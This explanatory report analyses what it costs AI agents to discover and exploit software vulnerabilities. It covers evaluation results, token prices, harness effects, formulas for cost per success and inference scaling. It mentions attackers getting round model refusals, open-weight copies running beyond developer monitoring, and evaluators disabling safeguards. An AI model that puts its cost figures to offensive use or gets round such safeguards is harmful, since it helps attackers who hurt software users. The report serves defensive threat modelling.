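# Cost-adjusted threat models for AI-driven vulnerability discovery

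## Finding software flaws by machine, and why the price matters

Vulnerability discovery is the search for software flaws that an attacker could use to break the software's security. For decades skilled people did most of this work, helped by programs that feed inputs to the software or analyze its code. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of it alone, and can also build attacks that exploit the flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme to give defenders early use of a powerful model, stated that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit vulnerabilities had "all dropped dramatically".

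A threat model describes who may attack what, by what means and for what gain. A cost-adjusted threat model also includes what the attack costs the attacker, counting failed attempts. Two technically identical attacks can be very different threats if one costs a hundred dollars and the other a million.

### From a flaw to harm

A flaw does harm only at the end of a chain of steps, and most flaws never get that far. First, a person or a tool flags a piece of code as possibly unsafe. This finding is only a candidate, and many candidates are false alarms. It becomes a confirmed vulnerability once someone shows that the flaw is real and that an attacker could reach it. The next step is to build an exploit, a program or input that uses the vulnerability to gain something, such as control of a machine. This can be much harder than finding the flaw, because modern systems have defences that limit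 many flaws to causing a crash. Finally, the attack needs a target that runs the vulnerable software, a route to that target and some way to profit.

A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the software's maintainers, so no patch exists. An N-day is one that the maintainers or others have disclosed, usually with a patch that many users have not yet installed (the N stands for the number of days since disclosure). An attacker can skip most of the search for an N-day because the disclosure and the patch both point to the flaw, but the attack works only against people who are slow to update. *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (Markovic, 2026) reports that Google's threat analysts and its security firm Mandiant found an AI framework that exploited already patched flaws without human input.

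Cheap discovery does not lead to harm at a fixed rate. On 3 November, Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that large vendors were fixing hundreds of vulnerabilities in a single update, and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in a month. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, but Martin (2026) noted in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses involved were new. On this evidence, the new findings had so far led mostly to patches, while AI had helped attackers make more use of old flaws.

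### Three ways to search

A fuzzer runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for crashes. The simplest kind takes a valid file, changes random parts of it and tries again. Most modern fuzzers also record which parts of the code each input reaches, and keep any input that reaches new code as a starting point for further changes. Developers often build the program with a memory-error detector, which stops the program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. The detector serves as the oracle, an automatic check that distinguishes real successes from false ones. Fuzzing costs little per attempt and needs little attention once it is running, but it can execute a flawed line of code without triggering the flaw. Anthropic describes a 16-year-old vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line that automated testing tools had executed five million times without catching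 the problem.

Symbolic execution runs a program on an unknown, x, instead of a concrete input, and collects the conditions that x must meet to follow a given path. Suppose a program enters a risky routine only if 3x + 7 = 1,000. A fuzzer that picks 32-bit numbers at random has about one chance in four billion per try. A symbolic executor passes the equation to a solver, which returns x = 331 at once. But thirty independent yes-or-no branches create more than a billion paths, and real programs have far more branches, so in practice the tool explores only part of the program or simplifies what it explores.

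A language-model agent is a language model working in a loop with tools. The model receives instructions and the source code, or what can be recovered of it. It outputs a command, and the surrounding software runs the command and returns the result as text. In a typical run, the agent reads code, identifies a possible flaw, writes a test, runs it and revises its assessment. The agent can also run a fuzzer or a solver, so the three methods overlap. Unlike a fuzzer, it can use comments, documentation and past bug reports, and it can look for logic errors that never cause a crash. It can also produce a convincing report of a flaw that does not exist, so a person or an oracle has to check its reports, which also costs money.

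### Tokens, harnesses and evaluations

Fuzzing and symbolic execution use ordinary computer time. An agent's main expense is inference compute, the computation used to run a trained model. Model providers usually sell it by the token, a small piece of text, often part of a word, that a model takes in or produces. OpenAI's listed prices for GPT-6 Astra, per million tokens, are $10 for fresh input, $1 for cached input (text the system has recently processed and need not process in full again) and $50 for output.

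The cached price matters a great deal for agents because the model receives the history of the run again at every step. At those prices, a hypothetical run with 20 million tokens of cached input, 1 million of fresh input and 200,000 of output would cost $20 + $10 + $10 = $40. If all the input were billed as fresh, the same run would cost $220, so a token count alone is a poor guide to the cost.

The same number of tokens can cost very different amounts on different models. One 100-million-token attack simulation cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to figures The Decoder reported from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced models. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. GLM-5.2 got about as far in the simulation as Opus 4.5 did,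 for roughly half the money. Prices also change over time. In April 2026 Anthropic priced Claude Mythos Preview at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. By November its successor, Mythos 5.2, cost $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*).

The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and limits. For example, it determines whether the agent can run a debugger, how it keeps notes when the history grows too long, and when it must stop. With a weak harness, a model can fail at tasks it is capable of doing. Constantin (2026) reported in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that when the consultancy set 18 models to break into a live network, only Claude Mythos finished, until a cheap harness closed the gap. A ranking of models may therefore partly reflect how well each one works with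 a particular harness.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions. It needs a set of tasks, a harness, a rule for success, a number of attempts and a token budget, which is the most tokens the agent may use in one attempt. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows how much the token budget can matter. The institute estimates how long each of its tasks would take a human expert, having timed people on over a third of them, and then works out the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time. That length was 16 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute allowed 2.5 million tokens per task, a deliberately low cap that keeps results comparable over time and, by its own account, understates what the models can do. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 always succeeded on five of the six longest tasks under the cap. When the institute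 removed the cap, the same model, now able to spend more money on tokens, also solved the sixth on every attempt.

### What the models can do in late 2026

The newest public test with a reported cost uses a cyber range, a simulated network built for practice attacks. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The range took five months to build. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

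Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, against 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra had no failed runs, so $168 is also a fair first guess at its cost per success on this range. Attacking a real network could cost more, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was watching the network or responding to alarms, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better start than AISI had intended. It could also cost less, since AISI expected a better harness or a human guiding the agent to improve the results.

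Finding a flaw in a program is a narrower task than breaking into a network, and FrontierCyber comes closer to testing it. FrontierCyber is a set of 226 challenges from the testing company Irregular on real, current software and hardware, again with nothing planted. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra also found several zero-days, including one in a widely deployed database system, for which it built an exploit that ran the attacker's code on the server. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

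### Why a success rate is not enough

Threat models have always accounted for the attacker's resources, usually on a rough scale from amateur to national intelligence service. Most attackers at the lower end lacked the skill and money for zero-day attacks. NCSC judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want, but highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of their operations. If so, attackers' means are the part of the threat model that most needs revision. RAND, an American research institute, makes this case in the title of *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Open-weight models extend attackers' means further, since users can remove the safeguards and run copies where, as AISI points out, no developer can monitor them.

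Evaluations usually report how often a model succeeds. An invented example shows how this can mislead. Model A succeeds in 1% of its runs, and each run costs $1. Model B succeeds in 20% of its runs, at $100 each. On a chart of success rates B looks twenty times as dangerous. The expected cost per success is the cost of all attempts, failed ones included, divided by the number of successes:

| | Success rate | Cost per run | Runs per success | Cost per success |
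|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | $1 | 100 | $100 |
| Model B | 20% | $100 | 5 | $500 |

Model A, the "weaker" one, costs a fifth as much per success as B. An attacker with $1,000 can expect ten successes from A and two from B. With $100, the chance of at least one success is 63% with A (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 20% with B. An attacker with $20 cannot afford B but has an 18% chance of at least one success with A.

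These calculations treat each run's success as independent of the others. If A instead always breaks one target in 100 and never breaks the other 99, its average success rate is still 1%, but an attacker who wants to break one of those 99 will fail however many times they repeat the run. The comparison also changes if a person has to inspect the result of every run, because each success then requires an average of 100 inspections with A and only five with B. Above about $4.20 per inspection, B becomes the cheaper model. An automatic oracle removes most of this work, which is one reason some kinds of flaw are much cheaper to find than others. If the runs touch a live system, A also gives the defenders many more chances to notice, because it fails an average of 99 times for each success, compared with four for B.

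Among real models, a higher success rate does not always bring a lower cost per success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model's average cost per success was similar to, or slightly higher than, that of its predecessor, GPT-5.5. Irregular found successful runs substantially cheaper with GPT-6 Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it assumed that both models cost the same per token, and OpenAI lists Astra at two and a half times Sol's price. The comparison also leaves out the cost of failed runs. Astra plainly succeeds more often, but it is harder to tell from these figures whether its cost per success is lower.

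Adding cost to the threat model raises three questions. What does a finding cost at a stated stage between suspicion and working exploit, and how does that compare with the cost of fuzzing or symbolic execution? How does the cost change the set of plausible attackers, given that some have $20 and others a state budget, and that a flaw worth millions to one may be worthless to another? And where should evaluation thresholds lie? A threshold is a measured level of capability at which a developer or regulator has said that safeguards must change. OpenAI concluded that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" cyber threshold, which it explained as meaning that the model, given suitable tools and access, can discover unknown flaws and work out new attacks on a wide range of well-defended systems without a human directing it. This explanation covers tools, access and autonomy but sets no limit on cost,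 so a model that needs $100 per success and one that needs $10 million could both fit it.

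## Defining a finding and working out its cost

Cost per finding is an amount of money divided by the number of findings, and both depend on what one decides to include. The count comes first here because "finding" covers many different things.

### What counts as a finding

*Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) distinguishes several things that public debate tends to group together as "bugs". A candidate is unconfirmed. It becomes an accepted vulnerability when the software's maintainer or security team confirms that it is a security issue. An accepted vulnerability is exploitable if there is a credible way to attack it under a stated threat model. An exploit chain combines flaws and techniques to gain access or control under real operating conditions.

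The count can shrink a great deal between stages. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running tally of the flaws its models have found in open-source software. The last column below shows an invented budget of $1 million divided by each count.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 | Cost each, if the program had cost $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | $26 |
| Confirmed by an outside security firm | 6,009 | $166 |
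| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | $197 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | $275 |
| Patched | 629 | $1,590 |

The same work could therefore cost $26 or $1,590 per finding. The outside firms had reviewed only 6,376 candidates, so most of the drop to 6,009 confirmed flaws reflects a shortage of reviewers, not false alarms. If their 94.2% confirmation rate held for every candidate, there would be nearly 36,000 real flaws at $28 each. It may not hold, because the program prioritizes findings that look severe. The reports are also not a subset of the confirmed flaws, because 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without the outside check.

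The number of patches depends on the maintainers as well as on the quality of the reports. Before language models, maintainers fixed only 5 to 26% of the reports that outsiders sent them in bulk, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of language models in vulnerability research. Anthropic's 12% falls within that range, and some of its patches are probably still to come.

The number of confirmed findings can overstate the number of distinct new flaws, depending on how "confirmed" is defined. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company's confirmation rate includes duplicates and real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, questioned an earlier rate of 91.4% because the public ledger held more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones. This does not refute the rate, since Anthropic counts duplicates as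 true positives and some withdrawn entries only make way for an edited version. The count falls further if it includes only findings confirmed as high or critical severity. Reviewers assessed 1,752 findings that Claude Mythos Preview had rated high or critical, and Anthropic reported that 90.6% were real but only 62.4% were confirmed as high or critical.

The stage that matters depends on who is paying. A defender wants an accepted report or, better, a patch, while an attacker wants an exploitable flaw or a working exploit and gains nothing from a maintainer accepting the report. None of the rows in the table counts exploitable flaws or working exploits.

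### The cost equations

Pesoli and colleagues split the cost of a campaign into five parts. With their subscripts simplified:

campaign cost = G + V + I + R + T

G is the cost of generating candidates. V is the cost of validating them by reproducing each one and removing duplicates and false alarms. I is the cost of assessing impact, including whether a confirmed flaw is exploitable. An attacker doesn't incur the last two costs, which are R, the cost of preparing tests and a patch, and T, the recipient's cost of reviewing the report and shipping the fix.

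For a model that charges by the token:

G = runs × (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price) + tools

The token counts are averages per run. "Tools" covers everything else the search needs, such as build machines, isolated test environments and storage. For agents, cached input needs a third term at its own lower price.

The human work is hours multiplied by pay:

V = N × h × w

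N is the number of candidate reports, h the hours needed to validate one, and w the full hourly cost of the person, overheads included. I, R and T have the same form, each with its own hours and pay. They apply only to confirmed flaws, so their count is N × s, where s is the share of candidates that turn out to be genuine vulnerabilities. If e is the share of those that are exploitable, then:

cost per validated finding = (G + V) / (N × s)

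cost per impact-backed finding = (G + V + I) / (N × s × e)

For a fix that a maintainer has accepted, the numerator is G + V + R + T and the denominator is again N × s.

Substituting for V gives a cost per validated finding of (G/N + h × w) / s. Each candidate costs its share of the search plus the cost of checking it, and dividing by s spreads the cost of the false alarms over the real flaws. Checking costs more than searching whenever h × w is larger than G/N.

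The example below uses real counts from a campaign on the Firefox browser. In two weeks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 produced 112 reports, of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, accepted 22 as vulnerabilities. Neither the model bill nor the checking time is public, so Pesoli and colleagues try ranges of $5,000 to $20,000 for the model and harness, and half an hour to two hours per report for an expert who costs $100 to $250 an hour. The example uses the midpoints of these ranges and two invented figures for impact.

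| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reports (N) | 112 | Published |
| Accepted vulnerabilities (N × s) | 22 | Published |
| Model and harness (G) | $12,500 | Assumed, midpoint |
| Validation (V) | 112 × 1.25 hours × $175 = $24,500 | Assumed, midpoints |
| Impact assessment (I) | 22 × 8 hours × $175 = $30,800 | Invented |
| Exploitable share (e) | One half, so 11 flaws | Invented |

The search costs $112 per report, or $568 per accepted vulnerability. With validation included, each validated finding costs $1,682 ($37,000 / 22), and two thirds of that pays for human labor. Each impact-backed finding costs $6,164 ($67,800 / 11).

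At $175 an hour, human checking costs more than the model only if each report takes longer than about 38 minutes to check. With the lowest checking cost in the range and the highest model bill, the model costs more than three times as much as the checking. The count of 112 includes only unique reports that reached Mozilla, so V omits any time Anthropic spent on candidates it discarded beforehand.

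Better evidence lowers h. An input that reliably crashes the program can save a reviewer from reconstructing the report's argument, but the reviewer still has to check the input. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of AI in open-source bug reporting, reports that maintainers reject 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers (inputs or scripts meant to trigger the bug), compared with 5.14% of other reproducers.

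### Why cost per reported finding rewards false alarms

Suppose a scan costs $1,000 and produces 50 reports, 10 of them real. If its operator loosens the filter, the same scan produces 500 reports, including the same 10 real flaws. The cost per reported finding falls from $20 to $2, but if each report costs $200 to check, the cost per validated finding rises from $1,100 to $10,100. A buyer who compared the settings by cost per reported finding would choose the looser filter and pay about nine times as much for each validated finding.

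Published figures can mislead when they count findings that haven't been validated. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which uses a project's past patches to look for similar flaws, lists findings and costs by model. GPT-5.6 Luna produced 125 findings for $71, or $0.57 each. GPT-5.5 produced 127 for $900, or about $7 each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 8 for $330, or about $41 each. These findings had not yet been validated by running the program, so readers can't tell from the counts alone how much of Sonnet's lower total is due to missing real flaws and how much to avoiding false ones.

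Some findings are also real bugs with no security consequence. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, described a set of 45 AI findings on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026). His team confirmed five as vulnerabilities and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the remaining one would have introduced the flaw it was supposed to remove. The 36 ordinary bugs may be useful to a developer, but for an attacker the cost per vulnerability is nine times the cost per finding.

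False alarms can raise the cost of finding each real flaw even when the search itself has not changed. LWN reported Stenberg's estimate that real security flaws had fallen from about one in six reports to one in 20 or 30. If each report takes an hour to check, the checking time per real flaw rises from about 6 hours to between 20 and 30.

One solution is to count only results that an agent cannot fake. pwnkit's *Cost per Flag* (2026), a blog post from the maker of an automated security-testing agent, recommends dividing the total bill by the number of "flags" captured. A flag is a secret string in a test system that the agent obtains by breaking in. pwnkit's agent solved 93 of 95 challenges for $483.75, or $5.20 per flag. The post also gives a cost of $0.48 per run, which implies about a thousand runs, or more than ten per challenge. The 97.9% success rate does not reflect these repeated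 attempts. But real software has no planted flags, so an oracle or a reviewer has to decide what counts as a finding.

### What to include in the bill

The cost of a finding should include failed runs and account for the harness's effect on how many runs fail. In *Where Do the Tokens Go?*, Lu and Chen (2026) gave agents ten tasks from CyberGym, a benchmark of real vulnerabilities in open-source programs. The agent had two hours to find a flaw and construct an input that crashed the program. Three of the harnesses used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The costs below cover all ten runs, successful or not.

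| Harness | Total cost | Any crash | Cost per crash | Benchmark's flaw | Cost per benchmark flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | $8.58 | 10 of 10 | $0.86 | 8 of 10 | $1.07 |
| EnIGMA | $21.06 | 5 of 10 | $4.21 | 5 of 10 | $4.21 |
| Cybench | $49.34 | 5 of 10 | $9.87 | 3 of 10 | $16.45 |

The columns for the benchmark's flaw use a stricter test, in which the same input must crash the original program but not the patched one. Changing only the harness raises the cost per crash more than elevenfold and the cost per benchmark flaw fifteenfold. Each harness attempted each task only once, so luck could explain some of the gap, though probably not most of it.

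Cost estimates can easily leave out helper models. One method that Lu and Chen tested used extra model calls to rank possible flaws before the main agent began. It cut the main model's bill in the Codex harness by 39% but raised the total by 15%. These totals still omit the computation that built maps of the code for another method, and the servers that checked the results. Estimates can also leave out machines that a researcher already owns. *The History Is the Detector* counts one model as free because it ran on a local graphics processor, but an attacker without such a processor would have to rent or buy one.

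Building the harness costs F once, and each finding adds a cost m for tokens and checking, so the average cost over n findings is F/n + m. With a hypothetical F of $50,000 and m of $500, ten findings cost $5,500 each and a thousand cost $550 each. An attacker who downloads a finished harness pays only m per finding. For this reason, Pesoli and colleagues recommend that published reports of campaigns include the engineering effort as a separate figure.

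In practice, m is not constant, because repeated searches of the same code turn up the same flaws. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) ran a scanner twice with each of a range of models. Depending on the model, a single run found on average 68 to 91% of the two runs' combined total of distinct confirmed flaws. If both runs cost the same, each new flaw in the second run costs between two and ten times as much as a flaw in the first.

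### Expected cost per success

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* proposes the measure illustrated above with the invented models A and B. Irregular gives two results from a leading model from around the time of GPT-5.2's release. One is from a cryptography challenge in which the target misused an encryption scheme. The other is from a network challenge in which the agent had to move between machines and exploit a recently disclosed flaw.

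| Challenge | Success rate | Average cost per run | Average cost of a successful run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 1.7% | $3.81 | $2.87 | $224 |
| Network | 4.16% | $40.18 | $7.15 | $965 |

The model's success rate is more than twice as high on the network challenge, but a success there costs over four times as much. Irregular argues that both challenges are practically solved for an attacker who can keep trying, because many attackers can afford either sum. This is reasonable for attackers who lose nothing by failing, but the argument is much weaker where a failed attempt alerts the defenders.

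The successful runs were cheap because the agent stopped when it reached the goal, whereas failing runs could continue to the limit of 100 steps in the cryptography challenge and 1,000 in the network challenge. Let p be the success rate, S the average cost of a successful run and F now the average cost of a failed one. An average success comes with (1 − p)/p failures, so:

expected cost per success = S + F × (1 − p)/p

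In the cryptography challenge, one success costs $2.87 plus about 58 failures at $3.83 each. Quoting only the successful run would understate the cost 78-fold, or 135-fold in the network challenge. It is easy to make the same error after a real discovery. In a campaign on the OpenBSD operating system, the run that found the best-known flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost up to $20,000. A lower step limit makes each failure cheaper but cuts off some runs that would have succeeded.

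Leaving out failures can reverse a comparison. Lu and Chen tested a method that shortens the agent's record of its own work. The method cut Codex's total cost by 26% over all ten tasks, but raised it by 10% on the seven tasks that Codex solved both with and without the method. All of the saving came from the other three tasks, which a comparison of successful runs would leave out.

### How much luck is in the number

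An expected cost is an average, so an attacker who budgets exactly that amount may well fail. If every run has the same chance p of success, independently of the others, the chance that n runs all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for n gives the number of runs that bring a 95% chance of at least one success:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For the cryptography challenge, n is about 175 runs, which cost roughly $670. An attacker who stops at the first success spends $224 on average, but a budget of $224 gives only a 64% chance of success. Half of all attackers would succeed within 41 runs, for at most $156. When p, the chance of success per run, is low, n is close to 3/p, so near-certainty costs about three times the expected cost per success. For the network challenge, n is 71 runs, which cost about $2,850.

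These calculations treat p as known, but evaluators have to estimate it, often from very few successes. One success in 24 runs gives a rate of 4.17%, almost exactly the published figure for the network challenge. If Irregular's sample was that small, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.1% to 21% for the success rate, and $190 to $38,000 for the cost per success. Reporting only "$965" would then imply far too much precision. More successes would narrow the range quickly, and publishing the number of runs next to the average takes little effort.

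If n runs produce no successes, the same equation gives an upper limit on p. If p were above about 3/n, the chance of seeing no successes would be below 5%, so p is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence. When each run costs c, the expected cost per success, c/p, is then at least about c × n/3, which is a third of the money spent. A hundred failed runs at $10 each therefore support only an estimate of "at least about $330 per success". The expected cost has no upper limit, because p may be zero.

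Irregular contrasts a task that remains unsolved after $10,000 of tokens with one that the evaluator abandons after $2. By this rule, the lower bounds on the cost of solving them are about $3,300 and 67 cents. A report that a model never solved a task is therefore of little use unless it includes the amount spent.

The rule applies only if the model attempted the task. In *Discovery or Memorization?* (2026), a benchmark of flaws in the business logic of real applications, GPT-6 Astra refused all 20 of its scheduled runs in an experiment with larger budgets. Counting those refusals as failures would suggest a success rate of at most 15%, but the runs didn't measure a success rate. The benchmark lists blocked runs separately and leaves the model unranked. An attacker who gets round the refusals, or uses an open-weight model without them, could see a very different rate.

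### When some flaws are harder than others

The formulas above assume one success rate, but the rate varies between targets. If an agent finds one flaw in 19% of runs and another in 1%, the average rate is 10%, and at $1 a run the pooled cost per success is $10. The cost per success is $5.26 for the easy flaw and $100 for the hard one. At the average rate, the formula for a 95% chance of success gives 29 runs. After 29 runs on each target, the agent has a 99.8% chance of having found the easy flaw and a 25% chance of having found the hard one, an average of about 62%. Reaching a 95% chance on the hard flaw takes 299 runs.

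The pooled figure is still the correct cost per success for an attacker who spreads runs evenly over the targets and does not care which one they succeed on. It is misleading, as with model A above, for an attacker who wants a particular target. The same distinction matters when there are no successes. A hundred failures on one target put an upper limit on the success rate for that target only. One failure on each of a hundred randomly chosen targets limits the average rate, but a few of them could still be easy.

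Differences of this kind are common in related work. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 99 programming problems, with five runs per problem. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Treating a model's 495 runs as independent made the confidence interval about half as wide as it should be for predicting performance on new problems. These were short coding problems, and the models ran on settings that kept their output fairly consistent, so the 80% may not carry over to agents searching for vulnerabilities. The same remedy still applies to those agents, which is to calculate the uncertainty from the variation between targets and not count extra runs on one target as extra targets.

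The best direct test on security flaws so far is *Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, a 2026 workshop paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. Simecek, Cadek and Buran ran 50 models ten times each on 50 public vulnerabilities, for 25,000 trials. They deliberately chose vulnerabilities that models detected on some runs and missed on others. The set is good for studying luck, but it leaves out flaws that models always find or always miss, so the results are weak evidence about software in general.

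In *HoF-Bench*, a benchmark from the AI security company AISLE, Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues (2026) fitted a beta-binomial model. It allows the true detection rate for each pair of AI model and flaw to differ from the rate predicted from the AI model's skill and the flaw's difficulty. The parameter κ measures how closely the true rates cluster around the predictions, and when κ is very large, the beta-binomial model reduces to the ordinary formula. They estimated κ at about 6.8. Under the paper's explicit definition of κ, a pair with a predicted rate of 10% has about a 30% chance of producing no detection in 29 runs, compared with 5% under the ordinary formula. Reducing that chance to 5% would take roughly 480 runs. That figure extrapolates far beyond the study's ten runs, but it shows how expensive it can be to rely on repetition alone.

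In *Silent Failures*, the strongest single model found an average of 26.7 of the 50 flaws in one pass. Running it enough times to have at least an 80% chance of finding 45 or more cost $41. A mixture of cheap models reached the same target for under $1, probably because the models missed different flaws.

HoF-Bench supports the same conclusion, by a smaller margin. It tested ten models, all from the cheaper end of the market, on 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's own system had found. Four passes with the best model found 65 of them for $128, while twelve passes split across three inexpensive models found 70 for $66. When the harness first gave the models a briefing on the code, there were still 11 vulnerabilities that none of the ten models found in four passes each.

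Neither experiment measures the cost of finding a vulnerability from scratch. HoF-Bench gave the models the files that contained each flaw, which removes much of the search, and Pesoli and colleagues warn against treating such rediscovery as production work. Both cost comparisons also leave out the cost of human review. The HoF-Bench models produced 3.4 to 4.1 distinct findings per rediscovered vulnerability. At the $219 per check assumed in the Firefox example, reviewing them would cost about $740 to $900 per vulnerability, compared with one or two dollars for the model.

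## Choosing how much inference to allow

The chance that a run succeeds, p, depends on how many tokens the run may use, although the formulas above treat it as fixed for each model and target. An agent that needs 20 million tokens to break into a system will always fail under a cap of 10 million but may always succeed under a cap of 30 million, so a success rate means little unless the token budget is reported with it.

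Anthropic's *Building AI for cyber defenders* (2025) gives an early example of how far a result can depend on the money allowed. On CyberGym, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to reproduce known flaws from a general description of each. With at most $2 of model calls per flaw, it reproduced 28.9%. When Anthropic removed the limit and allowed 30 trials per flaw, it reproduced 66.7%, at about $45 per flaw. Much stronger models have since replaced Sonnet 4.5.

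### What larger budgets revealed

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and Irregular let each run continue much longer than usual. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt. Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each a cycle in which the model issues a command and receives the result. AISI's harness condensed older parts of the history so that the agent could keep working after filling the model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and Irregular used a similar approach.

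Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rates by about the same number of percentage points. For about 8% of the tasks, the models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and approached $100 on a few. With the same type of harness, newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones did.

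A larger token budget can raise a model's success rate but also increase the average number of tokens used per success. AISI gives the hypothetical case of a model that succeeds in 5% of runs with a budget of 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. If the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget between those points, each success takes about 40 million tokens on average with the smaller budget and about 130 million with the larger one.

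### Longer tasks need more tokens

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* showed how the token budget affects the 80% task lengths introduced earlier, which AISI calls time horizons. For the best models, the horizon on security tasks was about 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours at 50 million. The 14-hour figure is less certain. AISI reported in May that its longest task was 12 hours, so unless it has since added longer ones, the estimate extends beyond anything it tested.

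The budget also changes how fast the models appear to improve. For models released over the previous year, AISI's trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents…* reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days at the larger budget and 67 to 91 days at the smaller one. Differences in budget make horizons from separate studies hard to compare. The research firm Lyptus used 2 million tokens and a 50% success rate when it put the horizon of two leading models at roughly three hours, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

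A fixed token cap affects long tasks most because they need more tokens. For 78 of its own security tasks and 211 software tasks from the evaluation group METR, AISI compared the time each would take a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The token count follows a power law in human time with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0, so doubling the human time multiplies the tokens by about 1.6 to 2. Because these counts are minimums, a typical attempt uses more tokens than the power law predicts.

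AISI also gives rounded examples: thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. Given the exponent, an hour-long task should take at most about 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, not a thousand times as many, so the examples are best read as very rough orders of magnitude. The number of tokens needed also varies widely between individual tasks. With a budget below 30 million tokens, no model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. GPT-5.5 succeeded nearly every time on the longest of AISI's narrow tasks with 2.5 million.

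Newer models need fewer tokens for the tasks they can solve. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the June paper behind much of AISI's summary, estimated this effect for ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Output tokens per solved security task fell by a factor of about four from the oldest model to the newest, and by a factor of about 2.5 on the 27 tasks that every model could solve. The saving in money could be larger or smaller because prices per token differ between models.

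### Where more compute did not help

McFadyen and colleagues also ran six models on five benchmarks outside security, with budgets well above the usual ones. The table shows the average gain when the budget rose from the top of the usual range to the largest tested.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
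| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert questions | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |

The small gains on SWE-Bench Pro and TerminalBench partly reflect generous starting budgets. AISI's July summary reports an improvement of about 25% on these two benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit. The harness also contributed to the HealthBench result, because it ended a run when the model kept submitting equivalent answers. Nearly all the HealthBench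 runs ended this way, with most of their budget unspent.

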